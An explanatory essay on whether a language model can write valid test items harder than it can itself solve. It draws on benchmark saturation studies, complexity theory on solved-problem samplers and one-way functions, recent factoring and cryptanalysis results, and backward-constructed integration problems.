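# Whether a language model can write test items harder than it can solve

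## What it means to write an item one cannot solve

A benchmark is a standardized test that scores language models on a set of problems with known answers. People used to write nearly all of these problems, but language models now write a growing share. This raises the question of whether a model can write a problem, with a correct answer, that the same model would fail if given only the problem. People can make problems that are much harder to solve than to make. For example, anyone can saw a picture into a thousand pieces and then spend a week putting it back together. It is less obvious that a model can write a test problem it can't solve, because whoever writes the problem must also supply the answer, and the most natural way to get an answer is to solve the problem.

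### Why evaluators want such items

The demand for harder items comes from how quickly models master existing tests. New benchmarks "get created and solved with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and are close to the highest observed on it. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on 60 text benchmarks with the statistical noise in those scores, and found high or very high saturation in 29. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated. Hiding the questions did not seem to prevent saturation, although only four of the benchmarks hid them. Benchmarks curated by experts seemed to hold up better, but they also differed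 in age from the others, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Companies have been hiring better experts to write test questions for years. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, says that question-writing moved from undergraduates to PhD students to experts in each field, and that even the experts are now sometimes slightly wrong. Money and care do not guarantee that a test will last, either. Scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, and OpenAI then found that roughly 30% of its tasks were broken. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks the industry knows much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

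The shortage is worst for organisations that track models over time. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that this only works with a mix of tasks that the model can and can't solve. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated its task length at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR conceded that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks but still described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

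METR's original chart showed the length of task that frontier models can manage doubling every four months. At that rate, test tasks will have to be eight times as long in a year. An evaluator who starts writing them when a new model comes out is already late. The evaluator would like to finish a graded series, from tasks that today's models can manage to tasks that none of them can, before the successor (the later, stronger model) exists. Today's models are candidates for writing the series because they are cheap to run and can work without breaks, but whether their items would really measure a successor is a separate question.

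Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This early result is discouraging, but it concerns whole evaluations, whose usefulness is a matter of taste and judgment. Writing a single hard problem with a checkable answer is a much smaller task.

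### The parts of an item

An *item* is one test problem, made of a statement, a reference answer and a way to check a reply. The *author* is the model that writes the item, together with its prompts and tools. A *solver* is a model that attempts the item and sees only the statement.

Programming gives the clearest example. In *BenchEvolver* (2026), a system in which models turn old coding problems into harder ones, an item consists of a task description, a reference program that solves the task, a hidden set of tests, and the software that runs submitted programs against those tests. The reference program is the *reference answer*, the answer supplied with the item and used for grading. The tests and the software that runs them form the *checker*. More generally, a checker is whatever decides whether an answer or an item is correct. It can be a program, a proof assistant (software that verifies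 formal proofs step by step) or another model.

The reference answer should be separate from the checker because many problems have more than one right answer. In their paper on *AutoCode*, a system for writing competition programming problems, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a task that asks for any valid path through a graph. The checker has to test whether the submitted path is valid, since comparing it with the stored path would fail correct solvers. An item's author cannot always avoid this problem by listing every acceptable answer. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models that wrote such lists left out correct answers. Letting a model propose many candidates and then judge them itself did not fix the lists, because it judged its own candidates barely better than chance.

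A *valid item* is one whose statement is well posed and whose reference answer and checker are correct. Validity does not depend on difficulty. The *pass rate* measures difficulty as the share of a solver's attempts that succeed under a stated budget of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), tools and tries.

A pass rate means little unless the budget is stated. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI in which one model's score on a fixed set of science questions ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. On a coding benchmark, changing the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools) moved one model's score by up to 15 percentage points.

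Finally, a *cold solve* is an attempt by the author at its own item in a fresh session, without its construction notes. The attempt is necessary to find out whether the author can solve the item. Asking it how hard the item is takes less compute but does not work well. Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, had models label the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. All of the models struggled to label the hard ones, and GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. Those labels concerned difficulty for human test-takers, but models are not much better at judging difficulty for themselves. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), most models' difficulty ratings predicted their own mistakes with a score near 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human difficulty is also a poor substitute.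 In one of the domains that paper tested, more than 90% of the models could solve 70.4% of the questions that people found hardest.

### Four readings of "harder than it can solve"

People who say that a model wrote an item harder than it can solve may mean at least four different things, depending on how many tries the model gets and what resources it has. The last column of the table shows how each meaning applies to an imaginary counting problem that the model that wrote it would get right in one out of five cold solves on average.

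| Reading | The item is too hard for its author if | Verdict at a true pass rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | the author fails one cold solve | too hard, 80% of the time |
| Equal budget | the author fails most of many cold solves, with the tokens and tools that any solver gets | too hard, almost always |
| Authoring budget | the author fails even with as much computation as the writing took | probably not too hard, if the writing cost as much as sixteen attempts |
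| All comparable solvers | other models of similar strength fail too | open until the others have tried |

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.2, one attempt fails 80% of the time, four attempts all fail 41% of the time, and sixteen attempts all fail about 3% of the time. So an experimenter who runs a single cold solve will usually conclude that the author can't solve the problem, even though the author would almost certainly solve it at least once in sixteen attempts.

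If the author fails an item sixteen times in a row, we can rule out, at the 95% confidence level, any pass rate above about 17%. Four failures in a row rule out only pass rates above about 53%, so the author might still solve the item half the time.

The single-attempt reading gets worse as the number of items grows. Suppose an author writes a hundred items, each of which it can solve four times out of five. If it tries each item once, cold, it will fail about twenty, though none of those is beyond it in any interesting sense. This matters for real counts. Zhou and colleagues report that about 4.2% of their generated problems were solvable but beyond the model that wrote them, and that around 5% had a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.5. With a little bad luck, a problem from the second group would look like one from the first.

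The equal-budget reading is the sensible default. The author's cold solves get the same tokens, tools and number of tries as any other solver's, and the result is a pass rate rather than a yes or no, which also guards against overclaiming. Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 96.5% of a set of old problems but only 56.8% of the harder versions it had made from them with *BenchEvolver*. That average could equally mean that it always solves some of the new items and never solves the others, or that it solves each one a little more than half the time. The drop shows that the new items are harder than the old ones, but whether any are harder than the author can solve has to be established item by item.

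The authoring-budget reading is stricter, and it exists because writing a hard item tends to take a lot of computation. In *Autodata* (2026), an agent rewrites questions about research papers until a strong solver can answer them and a weak one can't. Of the rounds that failed, 80% failed because the question was too easy and 13% because even the strong solver couldn't reliably answer it. *BenchEvolver* allows up to ten rounds of rewriting per old problem, and in each round two models make four attempts each at any candidate that passes the validity checks. That can add up to 80 solution attempts per old problem, not counting the writing itself. If the author then fails a single ordinary attempt, a sceptic can fairly object that it used far more computation to write the item than to try to solve it.

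Suppose the model that wrote the counting problem attempts it sixteen times. There is a 97% chance that at least one attempt is right, but the model still has to identify which one. It can do this if it can check a candidate answer. If it can't, it has to go with the most common answer. With about three right answers among the sixteen, that works when the wrong answers scatter and fails when four or five of them agree.

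For anyone who wants to claim that constructing an item achieved something that more effort at solving would not have, it seems right to count the effort spent on discarded drafts. Those drafts arguably shouldn't count, since they did not produce this item. But an author that writes ten problems and keeps the one it failed has used search to find its own weak spot, and leaving out the effort of that search makes it look as if the author had known in advance which problem it would fail.

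The reading that involves all comparable solvers concerns whether an item is hard in general or only for its author. BenchEvolver left Anthropic's Claude models, which did slightly worse on the original problems, out of the set used to measure difficulty, because the system might otherwise have produced items aimed at Claude's particular failings. On the items that Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote, the two strongest of the other seven models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen-3.7-Max, had pass rates of 62.3% and 58.6%, close to Gemini's own 56.8%, so the difficulty was not peculiar to the author. An evaluator who needs items for the top end of a graded series needs this kind of evidence, since an item that is hard for one model but easy for its rivals is no use there.

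### Which cases count

An author that picks a secret answer and builds a problem around it can count as unable to solve the item, even though it has the answer in its notes and could recite it on demand. Solving means getting from the statement to the answer, and the author worked in the other direction. This holds only if the cold solve takes place in a fresh session with no trace of the answer. If a draft, a file name or a code comment leaks into that session, the author is reading the answer rather than working it out.

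An item does not count if the author could use code to write it and the solver could not use code to answer it. The author might find the answer by running a program through ten million cases, while a solver without a computer would need a clever shortcut. The solver's failure would then reflect its lack of a computer. Both sides need the same tools, and since the author is by definition a model together with its tools, its cold solve has to include them. If the author still fails with code, the item qualifies.

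A model that copies out a famous open problem can't solve it, and neither can anyone else. But the model has no reference answer, so it has not written an item, and copying a conjecture takes no skill. Some open problems are still good tests, because a proof assistant could check a proposed proof, or a short program could check that a proposed object has the required properties. They can't be placed in a series graded by difficulty, though, because nobody knows whether they are just beyond today's models or a century beyond them, or whether they have solutions.

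Garbled problems are the most troublesome because they pass all four tests. If a problem lacks a necessary condition or has the wrong answer stored, its author fails it on one attempt, on sixteen attempts and on any budget, and so does everyone else. The problem doesn't count because it is invalid, but its pass rate doesn't reveal that. Selecting for difficulty can concentrate such problems. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) reports that in R-Zero, a training system that kept questions on which a solver's answers partly disagreed, only 27.64% of the questions kept in the fifth round were valid. The final benchmark released with BenchEvolver excludes every problem with a combined pass rate below 5% as possibly degenerate. This also excludes any valid problem that no current model can solve, which is the kind an evaluator preparing for a successor would most like to keep.

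## Why making a solved problem can be easier than solving it

Complexity theorists, computer scientists who study how much computation problems take, have worked out when an author can get the answer to its own problem without solving it. They did most of this work in the 1980s and 1990s, but it applies to language models because a model with a code tool can run any of the practical procedures below.

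### Solving, checking and authoring

Finding which numbers in a list of fifty large numbers add up to a given target can take up to 2⁵⁰ attempts by brute force, or about a quadrillion. Checking a proposed selection takes one sum. Creating the problem together with its solution also takes one sum. The problem's writer picks about half of the numbers at random, adds them up and uses the total as the target.

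NP is the class of problems whose solutions a fast program can check, and P is the class that a fast program can solve. A program counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Whether P and NP are the same is the most famous open question in the field, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Researcher Who Explores Computation by Conjuring New Worlds* (2024). That question compares solving with checking, as does the *generation-verification gap*, the difference between how well a model can check solutions and how well it can produce them.

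A test item's author needs an answer to store with it, and being able to check answers easily does not provide one. Suppose an author writes down fifty numbers and a random target. It could check any proposed answer instantly, but it has no answer of its own and may not know whether one exists.

*Generating Hard, Certified Elements of NP-Complete Sets* (1989) examines whether it is easier to generate a problem along with proof that it has a solution than to find such a proof for a problem supplied by someone else. For some problems, it probably isn't. *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (Karg, Köbler and Schuler, 1999) describes Watanabe's proposal for testing programs meant to solve an NP problem. The tester gives the program random problems with known solutions, drawn to resemble those it will handle in use. Watanabe showed that for some NP problems no fast procedure can generate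 such tests unless two classes of exponential-time problems, RE and NE, are equal, which few theorists expect. So there are very likely problems whose solutions are easy to check but for which nobody can efficiently write a representative test.

*Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances* points out that generating problems at random and keeping only those a solver can solve can never yield a problem too hard for that solver. The same limit applies to a language model that gets its reference answers by solving its own drafts.

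### Samplers and one-way functions

A *solved-problem sampler* is a fast randomised procedure *G* that takes a length *n* and outputs a pair (*x*, *w*), where *x* is a problem of that length and *w* is a solution. Every pair must pass a fast check *R*. A fast solver that sees only *x* must have a negligible chance of finding any *w* that passes, where "negligible" means smaller than 1/*n*ᶜ for every constant *c*, once *n* is large enough. In a test item, *x* is the statement, *w* is the reference answer and *R* is the checker.

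Abadi, Allender and colleagues, in *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems*, studied much the same object under the name "invulnerable generator". Their definition is weaker because the solver only has to fail with some fixed probability, and only at infinitely many lengths.

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but, on typical inputs, infeasible to reverse. Lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam give the standard definition, in which a fast randomised program receives the output *y* of a randomly chosen input. Any such program must have only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives *y*, whether or not it is the original one.

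Solved-problem samplers exist exactly when one-way functions do, and the proof takes only a few lines in each direction.

*From a one-way function to a sampler.* Let *f* be a one-way function. The sampler picks *w* at random and computes *x* = *f*(*w*), and *R* accepts a pair (*x*, *w*) when *f*(*w*) = *x*. Sampling and checking are both fast because *f* is fast to compute. A solver given *x* must find some *w*′ with *f*(*w*′) = *x*. That means inverting *f*, which no fast program does with more than negligible probability.

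*From a sampler to a one-way function.* The sampler *G* makes its random choices by reading a string of random bits *r*, so *r* determines its output. Let *f*(*r*) be the problem *x* that *G* outputs on *r*, without the solution *w*. If a fast program could reverse *f*, it could take *x* and find bits *r*′, perhaps not the original ones, with *f*(*r*′) = *x*. Running *G* on *r*′ would then produce *x* again, together with a solution *w*′, and the pair would pass *R* because every pair from *G* does. This would solve *x*, which the definition of a sampler rules out for typical *x*, so *f* is one-way.

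The random bits in the second half correspond to the author's construction notes. Anyone who can work back from the problem statement to a usable set of notes can repeat the construction and get the answer. The author's only advantage is having started with the notes, so it lasts only as long as usable notes are hard to recover from the statement.

Hiding an answer inside a problem isn't enough to make it hard, because the problem can contain clues to the answer. A common test for search programs is the 3-SAT formula, a long list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The solver has to set every variable to true or false so that each clause has at least one true entry. An author can fix the settings in advance and then draw random clauses that those settings satisfy. Jia, Moore and Strain explain in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* that this tends to produce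 easy formulas, because most entries agree with the hidden settings.

Three entries can be true or false in eight ways, and the author excludes only the case in which all three are false. The other seven cases contain 12 true entries out of 21, so about 57% of the entries in the formula match the hidden answer. This bias gives a good start to a solver that sets each variable to whichever form appears more often. An earlier generator cancelled the bias by hiding both the answer and its exact opposite in the same formula. That made the formulas as hard as random ones for programs that search systematically, but WalkSAT, which makes small random repairs, could still solve them in polynomial time.

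*On Generating Hard Instances of Problems in NP* proves a completeness theorem by giving one generator of solved problems that is secure if any generator is. In principle, a test author therefore doesn't need to know which kind of problem is hard. In practice, nobody would want to set a test with this generator, and test authors use problems that people have long tried to crack.

### The teacher who wanted to beat Gauss

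*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, a 1995 survey by the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, is built around a story about the young Carl Friedrich Gauss. According to legend, Gauss's teacher told the class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and Gauss answered almost at once. Impagliazzo calls the teacher Professor Grouse and imagines him obsessed with revenge. Grouse wants to embarrass Gauss in front of the class by inventing problems that Gauss cannot solve. Grouse must be able to show the answers himself, or Gauss can reply that nobody else could have solved the problems either.

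Whether Grouse succeeds depends on facts about computation that nobody has proved. Impagliazzo describes five possible worlds, and *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) covers them in technical detail.

| World | What is true there | How Grouse fares |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the class could check |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but typical ones are easy | Finding a hard problem takes Grouse about as long as solving it takes Gauss |
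| Pessiland | Typical problems can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | Grouse can stump Gauss but has no answer to show |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Grouse stumps Gauss and then reveals the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists too | Grouse can even agree on the answer with another pupil while Gauss listens |

Computational Complexity's *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) describes Pessiland as a world where people can easily create hard problems, but not hard problems to which they know the solution. They can't write such problems even though they could check a solution if given one. A benchmark writer there could still collect open problems, but would never have a reference answer for a typical hard item.

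Grouse is also a much weaker mathematician than Gauss, but in the last two worlds this doesn't matter. The proof above doesn't depend on the relative talent of the sampler and the solver, only on the solver being limited to a feasible amount of computation. The story is therefore a fair model of a language model writing items for its successor, at least for items of this kind.

Nobody knows for certain which world we live in. One-way functions can exist only if P and NP differ, so proving that they exist is at least as hard as proving that P and NP differ. Andrews explains that if P equalled NP, a fast program could reverse any easily computed function, because finding an input that gives a particular output is itself a problem with easily checked solutions. Most cryptographers assume that we live in Cryptomania, and online payments rely on the same assumption.

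### Factoring, from four digits to 260

Multiplication is the best-known candidate for a one-way function. A person can multiply the primes 89 and 97 on paper in under a minute to get 8,633. Someone who sees only 8,633 can find the two primes by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but won't succeed until the 24th prime, 89. Checking the answer takes one multiplication.

The primes 89 and 97 were a careless choice, however, because their product, 8,633, can be factored without trial division. The first square above 8,633 is 93², or 8,649, and the difference is 16, which is 4². So 8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4)(93 + 4) = 89 × 97. This method, which goes back to Fermat, works quickly whenever the two primes are close together. An author who always picked neighbouring primes would write easy items, however long the numbers were.

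Multiplying two random 130-digit primes by the school method takes 130 × 130 = 16,900 products of single digits. Finding the primes is also easy, because about one in 150 odd numbers of that length is prime and a computer can test each candidate quickly. Recovering the primes from their product by trial division would mean trying roughly 10¹²⁷ primes.

Solvers do much better than that by extending Fermat's trick. They look for two numbers *a* and *b* whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target *N*. Then *N* divides (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*), and there is a good chance that exactly one of *N*'s two primes divides *a* − *b*. A quick calculation then extracts that prime. To find such squares, a program collects an enormous number of relations, each involving numbers that break up into small primes, and then uses linear algebra to pick a set of relations whose product is a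 square on both sides. The number field sieve is the most efficient published method of this type for large numbers.

In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products and offered prizes for factoring them. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, depends on the difficulty of factoring such products. Cook's *New RSA number factored* warns that the names are confusing because the number in them sometimes counts decimal digits and sometimes binary ones. RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits (862 bits), while RSA-896 has 896 bits and is only slightly larger. RSA Security finished this series of increasingly hard items decades before the solvers existed, and the hardest are still unsolved.

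Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) summarises his technical write-up. Lu used the number field sieve, running a heavily optimised version of open-source software on graphics chips (GPUs). The computation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu values at about $414,000. He ran it on spare capacity at no marginal cost, according to a passage of the write-up quoted on Hacker News. Cognition's coding agents helped write and tune the GPU code and organise the computation.

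Checking the factorization of RSA-260 is far easier than finding it. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) gives the larger of the two primes. Anyone can confirm the result by dividing RSA-260 by that number (Scientific American, *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*).

Later in September an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, factored RSA-896 with help from the company's Claude models and up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has "Heard This From A Few People"* (2026). Before these two factorisations the record was RSA-250, which a French and American team had factored in 2020. That computation took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a program that runs entirely on graphics chips,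 gives an idea of how the easier numbers on the list can now be factored.

| Number | Bits | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-100 | 330 | under 2 minutes on a consumer graphics card |
| RSA-155 | 512 | about 700 GPU-hours |
| RSA-250 | 829 | about 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | about 4,900 GPU-days |
| RSA-896 | 896 | up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | no public factorisation |

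The efforts come from different hardware and software, so they show only roughly how fast the work grows with the size of the number. A standard formula puts the work required by the number field sieve at roughly exp(1.92 · (ln *N*)^(1/3) · (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)). By that formula, RSA-260 should take about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the RSA-250 record, told Scientific American to expect roughly three times as much. The formula gives a 2,048-bit number about 90 billion times the work of RSA-260. At Lu's prices, that would cost some 37 quadrillion dollars, or a few hundred years of the world's economic output. The formula ignores lower-order terms, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

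### What a code tool settles, and what it leaves open

A language model can easily write a valid test item that it cannot solve. With a code tool, it can write a short program that picks two secret 1,024-bit primes and prints their product. Factoring that product is a well-posed problem, the reference answer is correct, and a response can be checked with a single multiplication. In a fresh session with the same tools, the same model will fail to factor the number however many times it tries, unless factoring is much easier than published research suggests. The item meets even the strict reading from the previous section, because the model would still fail with a million times the computation it used to write the item.

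The item is nearly useless as a test because all solvers fail it. An author can make the numbers smaller until some solvers succeed, but then the item mostly measures how much hardware the solver has and whether it knows the right software. It could also measure some engineering skill. According to Root.cz, Lu cut the computing resources known to be needed in practice for the sieving stage about tenfold, and a solver that could repeat this would be showing such skill. But Lu stresses that his result contains no new mathematical attack on RSA.

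Disguising the problem as a different kind of puzzle doesn't help either. Timetabling and many logic puzzles are NP-complete, so an author could translate a factoring problem into one of them, with matching difficulty. But a solver that failed at the resulting timetable would be failing at factoring, so an evaluator would learn nothing about its skill at making timetables.

It is still an open question whether similar asymmetries exist for the abilities that people want to test. An author might build a theorem outward from a proof it already has, plant a fault in a working program, or generate measurements from a law it has chosen. In each case it has information about how the item was made that the solver lacks. But cryptographers can point to decades of failed attempts by highly motivated people as evidence that factoring is hard, and a newly planted fault has no such record. The 3-SAT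 example also suggests that the first convenient way of hiding an answer often gives it away. An author in these fields therefore has to show by experiment that each item is hard.

### Hardness can expire

The theorem about samplers describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't imply that a 617-digit number is hard to factor. It can't show that any single fixed item *x* is hard, because there is always a very fast program that solves it, namely the one that prints *w*. Difficulty in this sense is a property of the sampler, so an evaluator who wants to know how hard the items on a given test are needs estimates of how much computation the best known attack requires.

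Those estimates can change suddenly. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message comes from a particular sender. Its designers had entered it in a US competition for schemes that could withstand quantum computers. Generating keys for HAWK is solved-problem sampling, with the public key as the statement and the private key as the answer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that, after the scheme had survived two years of expert review, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

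HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of recognising when two lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are the same grid described differently. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody had shown whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently. Mythos, working as a group of agents, found one. The first agent to look at the key idea dismissed it as infeasible, but a second made it work. The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management.

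For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. Real steps are slower, and Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says that the attack on the weaker version runs in a few hours. In theoretical terms little has changed, because the number of steps still grows exponentially with the size of the key. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the old level of security. But an evaluator's existing HAWK-256 items would have gone from impossible to routine, even though every one was still valid.

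Anthropic's lattice papers of November 2026, by contrast, changed the theory a good deal but made no practical item easier. Their main result is a quantum algorithm for problems underlying two newer US encryption standards. The computation it needs grows far more slowly with problem size than that of earlier methods, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) notes that at the sizes in actual use the attack would still need a galaxy-sized quantum computer.

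On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies didn't name any algorithm. They said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, and that they are withholding their methods. Both are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

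An evaluator can't tell from this which cryptographic items are easier than they look. Whatever the two companies found, those problems were never as hard as people believed, including the people who set them. The companies also say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards complicate testing, because a model that declines an item gets the same pass rate as one that tries and fails.

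A related problem turned up in Anthropic's second project of the summer, an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The model's first answer was that there was nothing to find. Over the next few days a researcher sent it a few short messages, mostly telling it to aim higher, and it found a way to make the best known attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster. A single cold solve on the first day would have been recorded as a failure. A model that fails to solve an item it wrote may likewise have stopped too early, so the failure doesn't prove that it can't solve the item.

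Homemade puzzles are probably easier to break than established schemes. The Hacker News (2026) reports results from CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks that academic researchers and Anthropic released in July 2026. Five models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to twelve of the full-strength ones. A cipher that a model invents for a test item has had far less scrutiny than these schemes.

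### How well models check their own work

A program can check the answers in the factoring, HAWK and fifty-number examples. When no program can do this, a model often has to, and whether checking is easier than solving for a language model is a separate, empirical question.

*Mind the Gap* (Song and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early study of how well models check their own answers. Models generated many answers, scored them, and kept the ones they rated highly. The gap was the resulting improvement in accuracy. One version of it grew steadily with training compute. There was essentially no gap on factual recall questions. On small sudoku puzzles, most of the models gained nothing from their own checking and only the largest benefited, even though a few lines of code can check a finished grid. If a problem is in NP, a fast program for checking solutions exists, but a model that doesn't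 run the program can still be bad at checking. The models in that study are old now, but the near-chance self-judgments in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* show that the difficulty remains.

Anthropic's two projects show that the difficulty of checking a result depends on its form. The HAWK attack is a program, so anyone can generate a random key and see whether the program recovers it. The AES result is a claim that one impractical attack is a few hundred times faster than another, and nobody can run either of them to the end. Mythos took about a week to come up with the method, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. This shows that when the answer is an argument, checking it can easily become the part of the item that takes the most work. It doesn't quite show that checking was harder than finding, since the finder was a model and the checkers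 were people who had to learn the field as they went. Cryptography Engineering adds that even a formal proof that a computer can verify depends on how the theorem is phrased, and that confirming the phrasing often takes a human expert.

For factual recall, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. To judge whether a certain chemist won a certain medal in 1931, a model draws on the same memory it would use to name the winner. If it never learned the fact, it can neither produce the answer nor recognise it.

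Such an item is still easy to write. An authoring model can open an obscure yearbook, turn one line into a question and store that line as the reference answer. In a fresh session without the yearbook, the same model may well fail to answer it. Writing an item can therefore be easy even when checking an answer is no easier than solving the problem. There are also problems whose answers are easy to check but which the model cannot write. But the fresh-session attempt at the yearbook item has to include the author's search tool, and the model will probably use it to find the line again.

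## Building a problem backward from its answer

*Backward construction* means choosing an answer first and deriving a problem from it. The item writer transforms the answer with an operation that is easy to carry out but hard to undo, publishes the result, and keeps the answer for grading. For example, the writer can multiply two secret primes and ask for the factors, but this item tests only factoring. Calculus, logic puzzles and programming have similar operations, and these produce items closer to what evaluators want to test.

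### An integral made by differentiation

Suppose an author picks the function *F*(*x*) = −sin(ln *x*)/*x*, for positive *x*, and differentiates it. The quotient rule gives the derivative of *u*/*v* as (*u*′*v* − *uv*′)/*v*². Here *u* = −sin(ln *x*) and *v* = *x*, so *v*′ = 1, and the chain rule gives *u*′ = −cos(ln *x*)/*x*. Putting these together gives

*F*′(*x*) = (−cos(ln *x*) + sin(ln *x*))/*x*² = (sin(ln *x*) − cos(ln *x*))/*x*².

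The item asks for the integral of (sin(ln *x*) − cos(ln *x*))/*x*², and *F* is the reference answer.

A program can differentiate a function without trial and error, because each way of combining functions (adding, multiplying, dividing, nesting one inside another) has a rule that gives the derivative from the parts and their derivatives. The program applies these rules from the outside in and stops when it reaches single variables and constants.

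Integration has no such rule for products, quotients or nested functions, so a solver has to try different approaches. Substituting *t* = sin(ln *x*) makes the expression messier, but *t* = ln *x* helps, because then *x* = *e*ᵗ and d*x* = *e*ᵗ d*t*, and the problem becomes the integral of *e*⁻ᵗ(sin *t* − cos *t*). The solver then has to recognize the integrand as the derivative of −*e*⁻ᵗ sin *t*, or integrate by parts. Replacing *t* with ln *x* gives −sin(ln *x*)/*x*.

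Some integrals can't be written as a formula made of the usual functions. The integral of *x*·exp(*x*²) is exp(*x*²)/2, but the integral of exp(*x*²) has no such formula. An author who works backward avoids this problem by starting from the answer. The Risch algorithm is a systematic method for integration, but Lample and Charton (2019) point out in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* that its full description takes more than 100 pages and that the mathematical software of the time did not fully implement it.

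Grading is easy because the checker only has to differentiate the reply and compare the result with the integrand. This means it also accepts *F* plus any constant. A current model would easily solve this integral, but an author can make a harder one by starting from a longer function, which is still almost instant to differentiate.

### The skew in backward-made integrals

Lample and Charton used this method to make 40 million integration problems for training a neural network. The alternative "forward" method is to write down random functions, have mathematical software integrate them, and discard those it can't do, so it produces only problems the software can already solve. Backward construction can also produce problems the software can't solve. The open-source program SymPy solved only 30% of the backward-made problems, and the commercial program Mathematica solved 84% of a sample when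 given 30 seconds for each.

One integration problem that Mathematica failed to solve has the answer arcsin(4*x*⁴ − 14*x*³ + *x*²). The derivative of this answer is a fraction whose numerator is 16*x*³ − 42*x*² + 2*x* and whose denominator is the square root of 1 − (4*x*⁴ − 14*x*³ + *x*²)². Mathematica could solve the problem in that form, since the numerator is the derivative of the expression in brackets. It failed when the square was multiplied out into a polynomial of degree eight. Much of the difficulty therefore came from a few lines of routine algebra, and differentiation alone would have left the answer almost obvious.

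The backward-made problems were also long compared with their answers. The problems averaged 70 symbols and their answers 21, while the forward-made problems averaged 19 symbols and their answers 50. Differentiating a random function usually makes it longer, so the backward method rarely produces short problems with long answers. For example, to produce the problem *x*³ sin *x*, the generator would have to start with its integral, which contains 15 operations and is very unlikely to be picked at random.

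After training on backward-made problems, the network solved 99.7% of new problems of the same kind but only 27.5% of forward-made ones, even with 50 guesses per problem. It had learned from the skew in its training problems that integration tends to shorten expressions, and it failed on functions as simple as *x*⁵ sin *x*. A test of only backward-made integrals would not have revealed this weakness.

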